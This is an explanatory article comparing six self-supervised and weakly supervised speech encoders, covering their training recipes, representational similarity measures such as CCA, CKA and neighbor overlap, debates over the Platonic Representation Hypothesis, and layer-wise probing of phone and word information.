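# Do independently trained speech encoders learn the same features?

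## The six encoders and what it would mean for them to share features

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns audio into a sequence of vectors, one for each short time step, or frame. Other systems, such as speech recognizers and emotion classifiers, can use these vectors instead of the raw audio, even if somebody else trained the encoder. Most speech encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learn from targets made from the audio itself and need no human labels. Research groups have released many speech encoders since 2020, with different training tasks, data and network designs.

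If two encoders learn the same internal features despite being trained differently, those features probably reflect something about speech, whereas features that don't match reflect how each encoder was trained. Six well-known encoders cover most of the range of training methods: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, w2v-BERT, MERT (which learns from music) and Whisper (which learns from human transcripts).

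### From sound to frame vectors

Several of the other encoders are based on the network in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), so it is described here in detail. Its input is a waveform of 16,000 samples per second, which passes through seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a short window of learned weights along its input and outputs one vector at each stop. The first layer stops at every fifth position and the other six at every second one, so the stack outputs one vector, or frame, for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, which is 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound. Only 49 full windows of that length fit into one second at this spacing, so *wav2vec 2.0* gives a rate of 49 frames per second, while others round to 50.

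A slice of 25 milliseconds is shorter than most speech sounds, so the vectors pass through a Transformer, a stack of layers with identical structure, to add context. In each layer, self-attention computes a weighted sum of the vectors from all frames in the recording, with a separate set of weights for each frame. A small network then transforms each result separately. The number of frames stays the same through every layer, but each vector depends on more of its context. The Base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the Large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech therefore produce about 500 vectors at each of the Base model's 12 layers.

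A layer's representation is the set of vectors it produces for a set of sounds. An encoder therefore has a dozen or more representations, which are useful for different tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, gave small task-specific networks a weighted sum of all layers and examined the weights. In the Base versions of HuBERT and WavLM, speaker recognition relied mostly on the lower layers, and recognition of phonemes and words relied mostly on the upper ones. In the Large versions, the middle layers mattered most for speaker recognition. Anyone comparing two encoders therefore first has to choose which layers to compare.

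Some encoders start from a log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform. The spectrogram gives the logarithm of the energy in each of usually 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing divides up pitch. Some also replace Transformer layers with Conformer layers, which add a convolution to the self-attention and so pick up patterns among neighboring frames more directly.

### The training recipes

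wav2vec 2.0 learns from a contrastive task. Training hides about 49 percent of the frames from the Transformer, in spans that average 299 milliseconds. Meanwhile a quantizer replaces each vector from the convolutional layers with a combination of entries from two learned codebooks of 320 entries each. For every hidden frame the network must pick the true quantized vector q out of 101 candidates. The 100 false ones come from other hidden frames of the same utterance. With c for the Transformer's output at the hidden frame, the contrastive loss is

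−log [ exp(sim(c, q)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/0.1) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. A second term rewards even use of the codebooks. Since the false candidates come from the same utterance, anything that stays constant through a recording, such as the identity of the speaker, gives little help in singling out the right one.

HuBERT uses the same network as wav2vec 2.0 but trains it on different targets. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first sort the frames into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each frame's cluster number serves as its pseudo-label, and the network learns to predict the pseudo-labels of hidden frames from the visible ones. After this first training round, they cluster the vectors of the sixth Transformer layer into 500 groups and train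 a new model on the new labels. HuBERT scores each possible label by the cosine similarity between the network's output and a learned vector for that label, divided by 0.1 as in wav2vec 2.0. The two objectives are therefore similar, though wav2vec 2.0 samples its wrong answers from the utterance while HuBERT uses all the other clusters. Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026), in *S-JEPA*, still describe predicting hard cluster labels at masked positions as the predominant way to train these encoders. They propose soft labels because hard ones discard the ambiguity of sounds that fall between two categories.

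WavLM is trained on HuBERT's task, but with some of the input audio corrupted. In a fifth of the training utterances, Chen and colleagues mix in a second speaker or background noise over less than half of the recording, while the labels still come from the clean original. The Base model gets only second speakers. To predict the labels, the network has to separate the main voice from the added sound. Without the mixing, the Base model's error rate at working out who spoke when rose from 4.55 to 6.03 percent. WavLM also lets the attention between two frames depend on the distance between them and on the current speech content.

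Two different models go by the name w2v-BERT. The original, from *W2v-BERT* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), has two stacks of Conformer layers, one above the other. The lower stack solves wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task, which also trains a quantizer that gives every frame a code number. The upper stack predicts the code numbers of the masked frames. Training minimizes both losses together, with equal weight, so it never has to stop for re-clustering as HuBERT's does. Version 2.0 is the encoder in a translation system from Meta. According to *SeamlessM4T* (2023), it uses two codebooks instead of one and adds another masked prediction task, whose labels come from a random projection. It has 24 Conformer layers and about 600 million parameters, and was trained on 1 million hours of audio in more than 143 languages. A few months later, *Seamless* (2023) raised that to 4.5 million hours,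 so "w2v-BERT 2.0" can also mean more than one set of weights.

For MERT, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use "the same model as HuBERT" but give it musical targets. One version predicts cluster labels computed from the spectrum and from the strength of each pitch class. The other predicts the codes of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor that represents each frame with eight code numbers. Both versions also reconstruct a spectrogram whose bands follow the octaves. A model that Li and colleagues trained on music with HuBERT's original kind of labels scored 15.6 percent at naming the key of a piece. Adding pitch-class information to the labels raised the score to 55.1 percent.

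Whisper learns from people's transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its training data as 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours with English translations. The encoder reads 30 seconds of log-mel spectrogram at a time, and a decoder writes out the transcript or translation. The encoder has no targets for individual frames and learns only through the errors in the decoder's text.

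| Encoder | Input | Layers | Objective | Training data | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | waveform | Transformer, 12 or 24 | pick the true quantized vector among 101 | 960 h LibriSpeech or 53,200 h LibriVox | 49 |
| HuBERT | waveform | Transformer, 12, 24 or 48 | predict pseudo-labels of hidden frames | 960 h LibriSpeech or 60,000 h Libri-Light | 50 |
| WavLM | waveform | Transformer, 12 or 24 | HuBERT's, with noise and overlapping speech | 960 h LibriSpeech or 94,000 h mixed English | 50 |
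| w2v-BERT (2021) | log-mel | Conformer, 24 or 42 | contrastive plus masked prediction | 60,000 h Libri-Light | 25, if spectrogram frames are 10 ms apart |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 80-band filterbank | Conformer, 24 | the same, plus a second prediction task | 1 million h, later 4.5 million h, multilingual | — |
| MERT | waveform | Transformer | predict clusters or EnCodec codes, reconstruct a spectrogram | about 1,000 h or 160,000 h of music | 75 (EnCodec version) |
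| Whisper | log-mel | Transformer, 4 to 32 | transcribe and translate | 680,000 h with transcripts | 50 |

The last column matters because a frame-by-frame comparison needs vectors from both encoders for the same moments, and MERT with EnCodec targets produces three vectors for every two of HuBERT's.

Newer encoders mostly extend these families. The nine models in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) fall into four groups: contrastive, HuBERT-style, WavLM-style and w2v-BERT 2.0.

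### How independent the six are

Strictly speaking, two encoders are independent if they start from different random values, train on different recordings, and learn from targets that were produced independently. Few pairs among the six come close to meeting all three conditions.

HuBERT, WavLM and w2v-BERT all reuse parts of wav2vec 2.0's design. HuBERT follows its architecture, including the window sizes of the seven convolutional layers, and WavLM uses the same seven layers. w2v-BERT uses the contrastive task, following *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), which had already trained Conformers with wav2vec 2.0's loss on Libri-Light audio.

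WavLM is more closely tied to HuBERT, because a HuBERT model supplied its training targets. WavLM Base learned to predict labels that Chen and colleagues clustered from the sixth layer of a first-round HuBERT Base. For WavLM Large, they clustered the ninth layer of the second-round HuBERT Base, the same layer that Hsu and colleagues had used to make the labels for HuBERT Large. Chen and colleagues could have used WavLM's own first-round model instead. They report that it was the better model, but that HuBERT's labels led to a word error rate 0.2 points lower in the next round. A label chosen from 500 carries at most nine bits per frame, so WavLM had to learn anything beyond that from the audio. Still, because HuBERT and WavLM share a source of labels, a strong resemblance between them is poor evidence that unrelated encoders converge.

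Several of these models also trained on overlapping audio. LibriSpeech and Libri-Light both come from LibriVox, where volunteers record copyright-free books, and both use its English recordings. The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM all trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The larger wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models and the 2021 w2v-BERT trained on between 53,000 and 60,000 hours of LibriVox recordings, and Libri-Light makes up nearly two-thirds of the data for WavLM Large. Some of what these models have in common may therefore come from training on audiobooks.

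MERT shares HuBERT's design but was trained without its speech data or labels, so a feature common to both would be more interesting than one common to HuBERT and WavLM. Whisper differs most from the other encoders, with a different input, different supervision and audio from all over the web. Radford and colleagues did not use the LibriSpeech training set, but the audio they collected from the web could still include LibriVox recordings. Their check for overlap with test data focused on a corpus of TED talks.

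Mismatches are harder to explain, however, when the encoders are very different. Whisper differs from HuBERT in nearly every respect, so a mismatch between them can't be traced to any one difference. A mismatch between wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base is much easier to interpret, since they have almost the same network, were trained on the same audio, and differ mainly in their training objective.

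### Three claims about sharing

A feature here is a direction in a representation whose strength follows some property of the sound. Its strength at a given frame is the projection of the frame's vector onto that direction. There is no reason to expect each of the vector's 768 numbers to correspond to a single property, such as pitch or nasality. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) builds on the idea of phonological vectors, in which each property of a speech sound is a vector and these vectors add up. If voicing is such a vector, the step from "t" to "d" should be about the same as the step from "p" to "b".

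A feature basis is a set of features from which a model's representations can be rebuilt as weighted sums:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Here x is a frame's vector, each f is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength at that frame. The same vectors allow many bases, just as one can give a position on a map by north and east or by two other directions. So "the features of HuBERT" is well defined only given a rule for choosing a basis. Training a sparse autoencoder, for example, favors a basis in which only a few features are active at once.

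Researchers who say that two encoders have learned the same thing may mean any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

Claim 1 is shared information, meaning that the same facts about the sound can be read from both models. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representations. There is plenty of evidence for this claim. Chen and colleagues trained identical small networks to recognize emotion on top of frozen Base models, and got 63.4 percent accuracy with wav2vec 2.0, 64.9 with HuBERT and 65.9 with WavLM, against 35.4 with plain spectral measurements. *Exploring Acoustic Similarity in Emotional Speech and Music via Self-Supervised Representations* (2024) reports that MERT, although trained on music, also does fairly well at emotion in speech, though wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the two speech models in the study, do better.

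But the claim is weak. The waveform already contains all of this information, and a probe only shows that an encoder has made it easy to extract. Two encoders could get the same emotion score even if one relied on pitch and the other on loudness. Even this weak claim doesn't hold for everything. In *SeamlessM4T*, speech rebuilt from clustered encoder outputs was worse with w2v-BERT 2.0 than with XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. *SeamlessM4T* attributes this to the combination of contrastive and masked prediction training, which supposedly favors content over sound. Neither task alone can fully explain the result, since XLS-R uses the contrastive task, HuBERT uses masked prediction, and the two performed about equally well.

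Claim 2 is that both models arrange sounds the same way, up to a rotation or a linear map. If the rows of a matrix X are one model's frame vectors and the rows of Y are the other's for the same frames, the claim is that Y ≈ XW for some matrix W. If W is a pure rotation, sounds that are close together in one model are equally close in the other. A general linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others, so a match up to a linear map is a weaker claim. Similarity scores such as CCA and CKA measure how closely the two geometries match.

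Claim 3, shared features, is that the same individual features occur in both models. It means that if we choose a basis for each model by the same rule, a feature in one will match a feature in the other that rises and falls on the same sounds.

If a perfect rotation mapped one model onto the other, claim 2 would nearly imply claim 3, because every direction in one model would have an exact counterpart in the other. Real matches are approximate, so claim 2 can hold when claim 3 does not. Suppose a model has ten uncorrelated features. Nine account for 99 percent of the variation in its vectors, and the tenth, a slight tremor in the voice, accounts for the last 1 percent. A linear map from a second model that has only the first nine would still recover 99 percent of the variation, despite missing the one feature that someone studying emotion might care about.

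Claim 3 matters because it would let researchers reuse work on one encoder for another. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in HuBERT that tracks anger, and shows that removing it from the frame vectors stops a classifier from detecting anger. If HuBERT and WavLM share only information, she has to start again for WavLM. If they share geometry, she can use W to map the direction into WavLM, but the overall score doesn't show how accurate W is for that one direction. If they share features, WavLM has a specific partner feature, and both the explanation and the intervention could carry over to it. She would still have to test this, because two features that are active on the same sounds detect the same thing, but the rest of each network, or the classifier on top, may use them differently.

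## Measuring whether two encoders arrange sounds alike

To test claim 2, that two encoders arrange sounds the same way, a researcher plays the same recordings to both and compares the vectors they produce. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the general method, which works for both brains and artificial networks. The researcher gives two systems the same inputs, collects a matrix of measurements from each, and applies a function that turns the two matrices into a single number. With speech encoders, this involves several choices, each of which can change the result.

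### From recordings to two matrices

Each row of the matrices X and Y represents one sound, and the sounds must be in the same order in both. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, so one can compare a Base model with a Large one.

With one row per frame, HuBERT's rows pair up with Whisper's, but not with those of MERT's EnCodec version, which has a faster frame rate. Comparing HuBERT with that version requires either interpolating MERT's vectors at HuBERT's time points or averaging both models' vectors over 40-millisecond windows. An hour of speech contains 180,000 HuBERT frames but far fewer separate examples, because each frame has nearly the same sound and context as the one before it. In both models, a frame's closest match will often be the frame next to it in time, which makes the models look alike for a trivial reason.

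Averaging the frames within each phone (a single speech sound), word or utterance avoids some of this, because both models then have one vector per unit whatever their frame rates. Averaging over phones or words requires their start and end times, which usually come from software that aligns a transcript with the audio.

Averaging also affects what the comparison measures. Averaging over each phone keeps most of what separates "s" from "a". Averaging over a whole utterance blurs that difference, since most long utterances contain a similar mix of phones, but it keeps information about the speaker's voice, the recording conditions and much of the emotional tone. Two encoders could therefore look alike when compared on utterance averages and quite different when compared on phone averages.

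Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. Two Base models with 12 layers each give 144 possible pairs, and two Large models give 576. Researchers may report results for all the pairs, compare layers at the same relative depth, or pick the best-matching pair. Before comparing, they normally subtract each column's mean so that a constant offset between the models doesn't count as a difference.

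### CCA, CKA and neighbor overlap

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts by forming one weighted sum of X's columns and one of Y's, with the weights w and v chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the sounds. It then repeats this with new sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones, until it has used up the p columns of the narrower matrix:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

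CCA score = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Some researchers average the correlations without squaring them. A score of 1 means that every column of the narrower representation is an exact weighted sum of the other's columns. The score stays the same under any invertible linear map, because the weights can undo it. For example, stretching a single direction of X a thousandfold doesn't change the score. A barely active direction, which may be noise, therefore counts as much as the strongest one.

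*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduces the noise by keeping only the leading principal components of each matrix before running CCA. These components are the uncorrelated directions along which the vectors vary most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for a fixed share of the total variation. Another variant, projection-weighted CCA, keeps all directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of one model's activity.

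Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between sounds. The matrix XXᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of sounds, the dot product of their vectors, which shows how similar they are in the first model. YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. If we write each table out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. For the linear version, the same number comes from a shorter formula:

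CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating or mirroring one model's vectors, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves the dot-product table unchanged apart from its overall scale, so CKA stays the same. Stretching one direction changes it.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a score should respond to such stretching. They found that networks trained from different random starting values have similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions carries information that CCA discards. In their tests, CKA reliably matched layers of one network to the corresponding layers of another, which CCA could not do. Elbanna (2023), in *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, used CKA on speech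 encoders, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

Neighbor overlap needs even less information. For each sound i, find its k nearest neighbors among the other sounds, once in X and once in Y, and count how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over all i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists. The score depends only on which sounds are neighbors, not how far away they are. A hybrid called CKNNA computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are neighbors in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

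| Score | What it compares | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | which weighted sums the two models have in common | any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | the same, for the strongest directions only | any invertible linear map that keeps the same directions in the selection |
| Linear CKA | dot products between all pairs of sounds | rotation, mirroring, uniform scaling |
| Neighbor overlap | which sounds are closest to each sound | rotation, mirroring, uniform scaling, and any distortion that keeps the same neighbors |

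### A perfect score without matching features

Take four clips of a voice: loud and high, loud and low, quiet and high, quiet and low. Model X has two features, whose strengths on the four clips are

a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1).

So a tracks loudness and b tracks pitch. Model Y also has two features:

(a + b)/√2 = (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (a − b)/√2 = (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0).

Y's first feature separates the loud, high clip from the quiet, low one and is zero for the other two. Its second feature separates the loud, low clip from the quiet, high one.

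If we plot the clips with one feature on each axis, they lie at the corners of a square in X. In Y, they lie at the corners of a square of the same size, turned by 45 degrees and mirrored. The distance between any two clips is therefore the same in X and Y. In the CKA formula, XᵀX and YᵀY each have 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has a Frobenius norm of 4√2 and the denominator is 32. All four entries of YᵀX have an absolute value of 2√2, so their squares add up to 32 and linear CKA is 32/32 = 1. CCA and neighbor overlap with k = 2 are also 1.

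But no feature of X has an absolute correlation above 0.71 with any feature of Y. Someone looking in Y for a match to X's loudness feature would find two features that each match it only partly.

Y still encodes loudness, as the sum of its two features divided by √2. Whether the two models' features match depends on how we choose a basis. If we use each model's own coordinates, the features don't match. If we instead choose the basis with the fewest active features per clip, we get Y's two directions in both models, because each clip then needs only one, and the features match perfectly. CKA is 1 in both cases, so a perfect score for the whole space supports claim 2 but doesn't settle claim 3.

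### What inflates a score

Scores can also be high when the models have little in common. If two encoders output only independent random noise, with d columns each, for n sounds, their expected linear CKA is about d/(n + d) and their expected CCA score is about d/(n − 1). For two Base models and 1,000 utterance averages, that is 0.43 for CKA and 0.77 for CCA. Real representations concentrate their variation in fewer directions than noise does, so CKA is usually inflated less in practice, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the inflation affects real networks too.

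CCA becomes uninformative once the vectors have as many dimensions as there are sounds. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps then gives the same result whatever the representation contains. Neighbor overlap is much safer because its chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the number of dimensions, or about 1 percent with 10 neighbors and 1,000 sounds.

Picking the best pair of layers adds a further bias. The highest of 576 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models can look more alike simply because they have more pairs to search.

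CKA also has a weakness that more data doesn't fix. It weights directions roughly by the square of their variance, so a few high-variance ones can determine the score. Suppose half the variation in each of two encoders comes from the difference between speech and silence, which both represent in the same way. The other half is spread evenly over 100 directions unrelated to the other encoder's. Linear CKA is then 0.25/(0.25 + 100 × 0.005²), or 0.99, while the CCA score is 1/101, or 0.01, and both are correct. A feature with 1 percent of the variation, such as the slight vocal tremor in the earlier example, would have almost no effect on CKA.

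The silence example also shows how sharing an input raises similarity scores. Both encoders receive the same waveform. Much of its structure, such as the differences between loud and quiet or voiced and unvoiced sounds, remains after almost any processing, so two encoders may agree on it without having learned anything.

Untrained networks also pass this structure on, and those with the same design tend to do so in similar ways. The score between untrained networks, called a random-network baseline, shows how much agreement comes from input and design alone. The score between two training runs that differ only in their random starting values, called a seed baseline, can serve as a practical ceiling. A CKA of 0.8 between two encoders means little if untrained copies reach 0.75, but a lot if two runs of the same recipe reach only 0.82.

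### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These weaknesses matter for a broader debate about whether all capable networks end up with the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) view images, text and sound as partial records of the same events, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and propose that networks trained on any of them converge on one statistical model of reality. They expect the similarity to grow as models get larger and learn from more varied data and tasks.

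One reason they give is that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so each added task narrows the choice. Another is that if a best representation exists, a large model is more likely than a small one to be able to reach it. They also concede that models that learn from different senses may never match completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its color.

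Huh and colleagues relied mostly on neighbor overlap. Among 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving images to the vision models and the images' Wikipedia captions to the language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its caption neighbors matched a vision model's image neighbors.

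The hypothesis is mainly about claim 2. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". The paper treats the idea that this representation consists of sparse features, which is closer to claim 3, as a further assumption.

### Calibrating against chance

Gröger and colleagues tested how much of this similarity was inflation. Their method is to shuffle the rows of Y, so that each vector from one model now sits beside a vector for some unrelated input. Any remaining similarity comes from chance, given the width of the vectors and the number of samples. In their simulations they did this 200 times and took as a threshold τ the value that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

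(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the raw score is below τ.

In the example with 1,000 utterances, τ for noise might be 0.44, and a raw CKA of 0.60 would shrink to (0.60 − 0.44)/0.56, or 0.29. When researchers report the best pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, pick the best pair again, and repeat. The threshold then accounts for the advantage of choosing from many pairs.

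They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. The vectors were between 0.19 and 8 times as wide as the number of samples, well into the range where CKA is unreliable. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Items had similar neighbors across models, but the distances between them did not match. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbors.

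A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and some similarity can remain after the trend disappears. But the loss of the trend makes a rise in raw CKA from small models to large ones poor evidence of convergence.

Two later papers dispute what survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing a local score that ignores exact distances with global scores that use them. The paper introduces a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the samples by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that both models share. After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability, as neighbor overlap did.

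You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. When they set the weight to fall to about 0.39 at a 10 percent disagreement, 39 percent of the local agreement and 35 percent of the global agreement remained. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement somewhat, but the rise in agreement with capability also flattened, which is more informative. They take this to mean that the models agree on relations at every scale but not on distances.

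Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the surviving agreement is local in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 items, ten neighbors make up about 1 percent of the total, and even a picture's nearest neighbor may not be very similar to it. When they searched for neighbors among 15 million items, overlap at k = 10 between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they raised k in proportion, to 1 percent of the collection. The two models agreed on broad categories but ordered the items within a category differently.

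They also measured how much CKA depends on a few strong directions. On ImageNet images with long captions, the top three directions carried 80 percent of the CKA weight. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of CKA between two vision models. The same ratio was only 51 to 58 percent for a rank correlation over all pairwise distances, which doesn't favor the strongest directions.

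Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) argue in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a wider space lets a model place its features closer to right angles, where they interfere less with one another, so part of the rise in similarity with width could be real. They also report that sparse features taken from two models often align better than the original vectors, which would mean that two models' features can match well even when their whole-space score is mediocre.

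### Similarity before training

Shuffling corrects only for similarity that arises by chance. Two untrained networks that respond to the same inputs in similar ways will still score above the threshold, because shuffling destroys that shared response too. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared trained and untrained language models by giving 800 reasoning problems to 14 models from 8 families and to randomly initialized versions. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

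Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared Transformer design and that training makes models less similar. The CKA values are raw scores from only 800 items, so they may well be inflated. Such inflation can't explain the neighbor overlap, because chance would give less than 1 percent overlap with the five neighbors they used.

The choice of layers is a bigger worry. Elsewhere in the paper, CKA between trained models is 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.274 in the layers after the point where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. An average over layers therefore depends heavily on which layers it includes, and training may have increased the similarity in the middle layers. The result shows that a high score needs a random-network baseline, but not that training always makes networks less alike.

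In the same study, CKA was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the order was reversed for mathematics. This is a reason to doubt that similarity reflects a good model of the world, because if models became alike by representing the world accurately, we would expect them to be most alike where they succeed.

Philosophical critics accept that representations align but object to the conclusion about reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this convergence as a representation of the probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies that such a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it, and that their hypothesis doesn't adequately explain what knowing the distribution would be.

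*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on covariance can't solve the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what fixes the content of a representation when several things would trigger it. If the angry clips in a speech collection are also the loud ones, two encoders may agree perfectly on a direction, and the score will be the same whether that direction stands for anger, for loudness or for either.

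Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision and language models, and none of it compares two speech encoders. Koepke and colleagues ran one test with sound, comparing an audio encoder with language models given captions of the recordings. Overlap at a fixed number of neighbors again fell as the collection grew, and stronger language models matched the audio encoder no better than weaker ones, perhaps because the captions were short.

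Two speech encoders should match more easily, since both receive the same audio. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models that took the same kind of input kept far more of their overlap in large collections than pairs that took different kinds. Six language models from different families also ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. High scores between speech encoders would therefore be no surprise. But sharing the same audio, and often the same network design, also raises the scores of untrained encoders, so the random-network baseline matters even more when comparing speech encoders.

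## Comparisons of released encoders, layer by layer

Most comparisons of released speech encoders test how well information measured independently of the encoders, such as phone labels or the pitch of a voice, can be recovered from each layer. Two encoders look alike if their results rise and fall at similar depths. This only shows that both encoders make the same information easy to extract, which is claim 1. Testing claim 2 requires a score that directly compares the layers of one encoder with those of another, and far fewer studies report one.

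### Where phones and words peak

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) made the broadest early comparison in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They ran 11 released models, including the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, on LibriSpeech recordings. For each layer, they used projection-weighted CCA to compare the model's vectors with either an 80-band spectrogram of the same sounds, the identity of the phone or the identity of the word. Each phone label is a list of 39 numbers, with a 1 for that phone and a 0 for each of the other 38.

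The spectrogram test used about 180,000 frames from 500 utterances. The phone and word tests used about 7,000 segments each, covering 39 phones and 500 words. To avoid inflated scores, Pasad and colleagues learned the CCA weights on 80 percent of the data, tuned them on 10 percent and computed the score on the remaining 10 percent. Each reported value is the average of nine such scores.

Pasad and colleagues also compared every layer with the vectors that enter the Transformer. In wav2vec 2.0, similarity to this input falls toward the middle layers and rises again toward the top. This fits its training objective, which is to identify quantized versions of those same vectors. HuBERT and WavLM predict labels made by clustering a deeper layer's representations, and their similarity to the input rises much less in the top layers. As a control, they ran an untrained network of the same design.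 Its representations barely changed from layer to layer, so the changes across layers in the trained models come from training.

Phone and word information both peak in the intermediate layers of wav2vec 2.0 and drop in the highest ones, while in HuBERT and WavLM they peak in higher layers than in wav2vec 2.0.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) repeated the analysis with more models, including Whisper. Whisper's layers become steadily less similar to its input and don't become more similar again near the top. Phone information peaks at an intermediate layer and then drops slightly, while word information increases until the last layer. Whisper's decoder writes pieces of words, so word information from the encoder is probably more useful to it than phone information.

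Later studies that used probes mostly agree. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) trained linear probes to identify words. Their accuracy peaked at somewhat more than 90 percent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Such a probe could identify a word from its phonemes alone, so the study also removed most of the phoneme information from the vectors, and the overall pattern stayed the same. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) probed single frames for phones. Accuracy was highest in the late middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and stayed high through the final layers of HuBERT and WavLM.

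The wav2vec 2.0 profile also holds for other languages. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on several languages and found that probes for phones and tones performed best in the middle layers. Models did somewhat better on the language they were pretrained on, but only in layers 5 to 9.

*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) reviews work on disordered and accented speech that also suggests the middle layers of Whisper's encoder are the most informative. In one cited study, layers 13 to 15 of Whisper Medium worked best for detecting dysarthria, slurred speech caused by weak muscle control.

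| Encoder | Similarity to the Transformer's input | Phone information | Word information |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | falls, then clearly rises | peaks in the middle, drops at the top | peaks in the middle (layers 7 and 8 in one probe), drops at the top |
| HuBERT | falls, then rises a little | strongest in the final layers | peaks in the upper layers (9 and 10 in one probe) |
| WavLM | falls, then rises a little | strongest in the final layers | peaks in the upper layers |
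| Whisper | falls throughout | peaks at an intermediate layer, drops slightly | rises to the last layer |
| w2v-BERT, MERT | no profile in these studies | no profile in these studies | no profile in these studies |

The encoders are most alike in their early layers. In all the models that Pasad tested on this point, either the last convolutional layers or the first Transformer layers correlate strongly with an ordinary spectrogram, although these models receive raw waveforms. The untrained networks scored only as high as the worst layers of the trained ones, so the convolutional design doesn't produce this correlation by itself. These encoders learned something similar from the waveform, though sharing a convolutional design may have made that easier.

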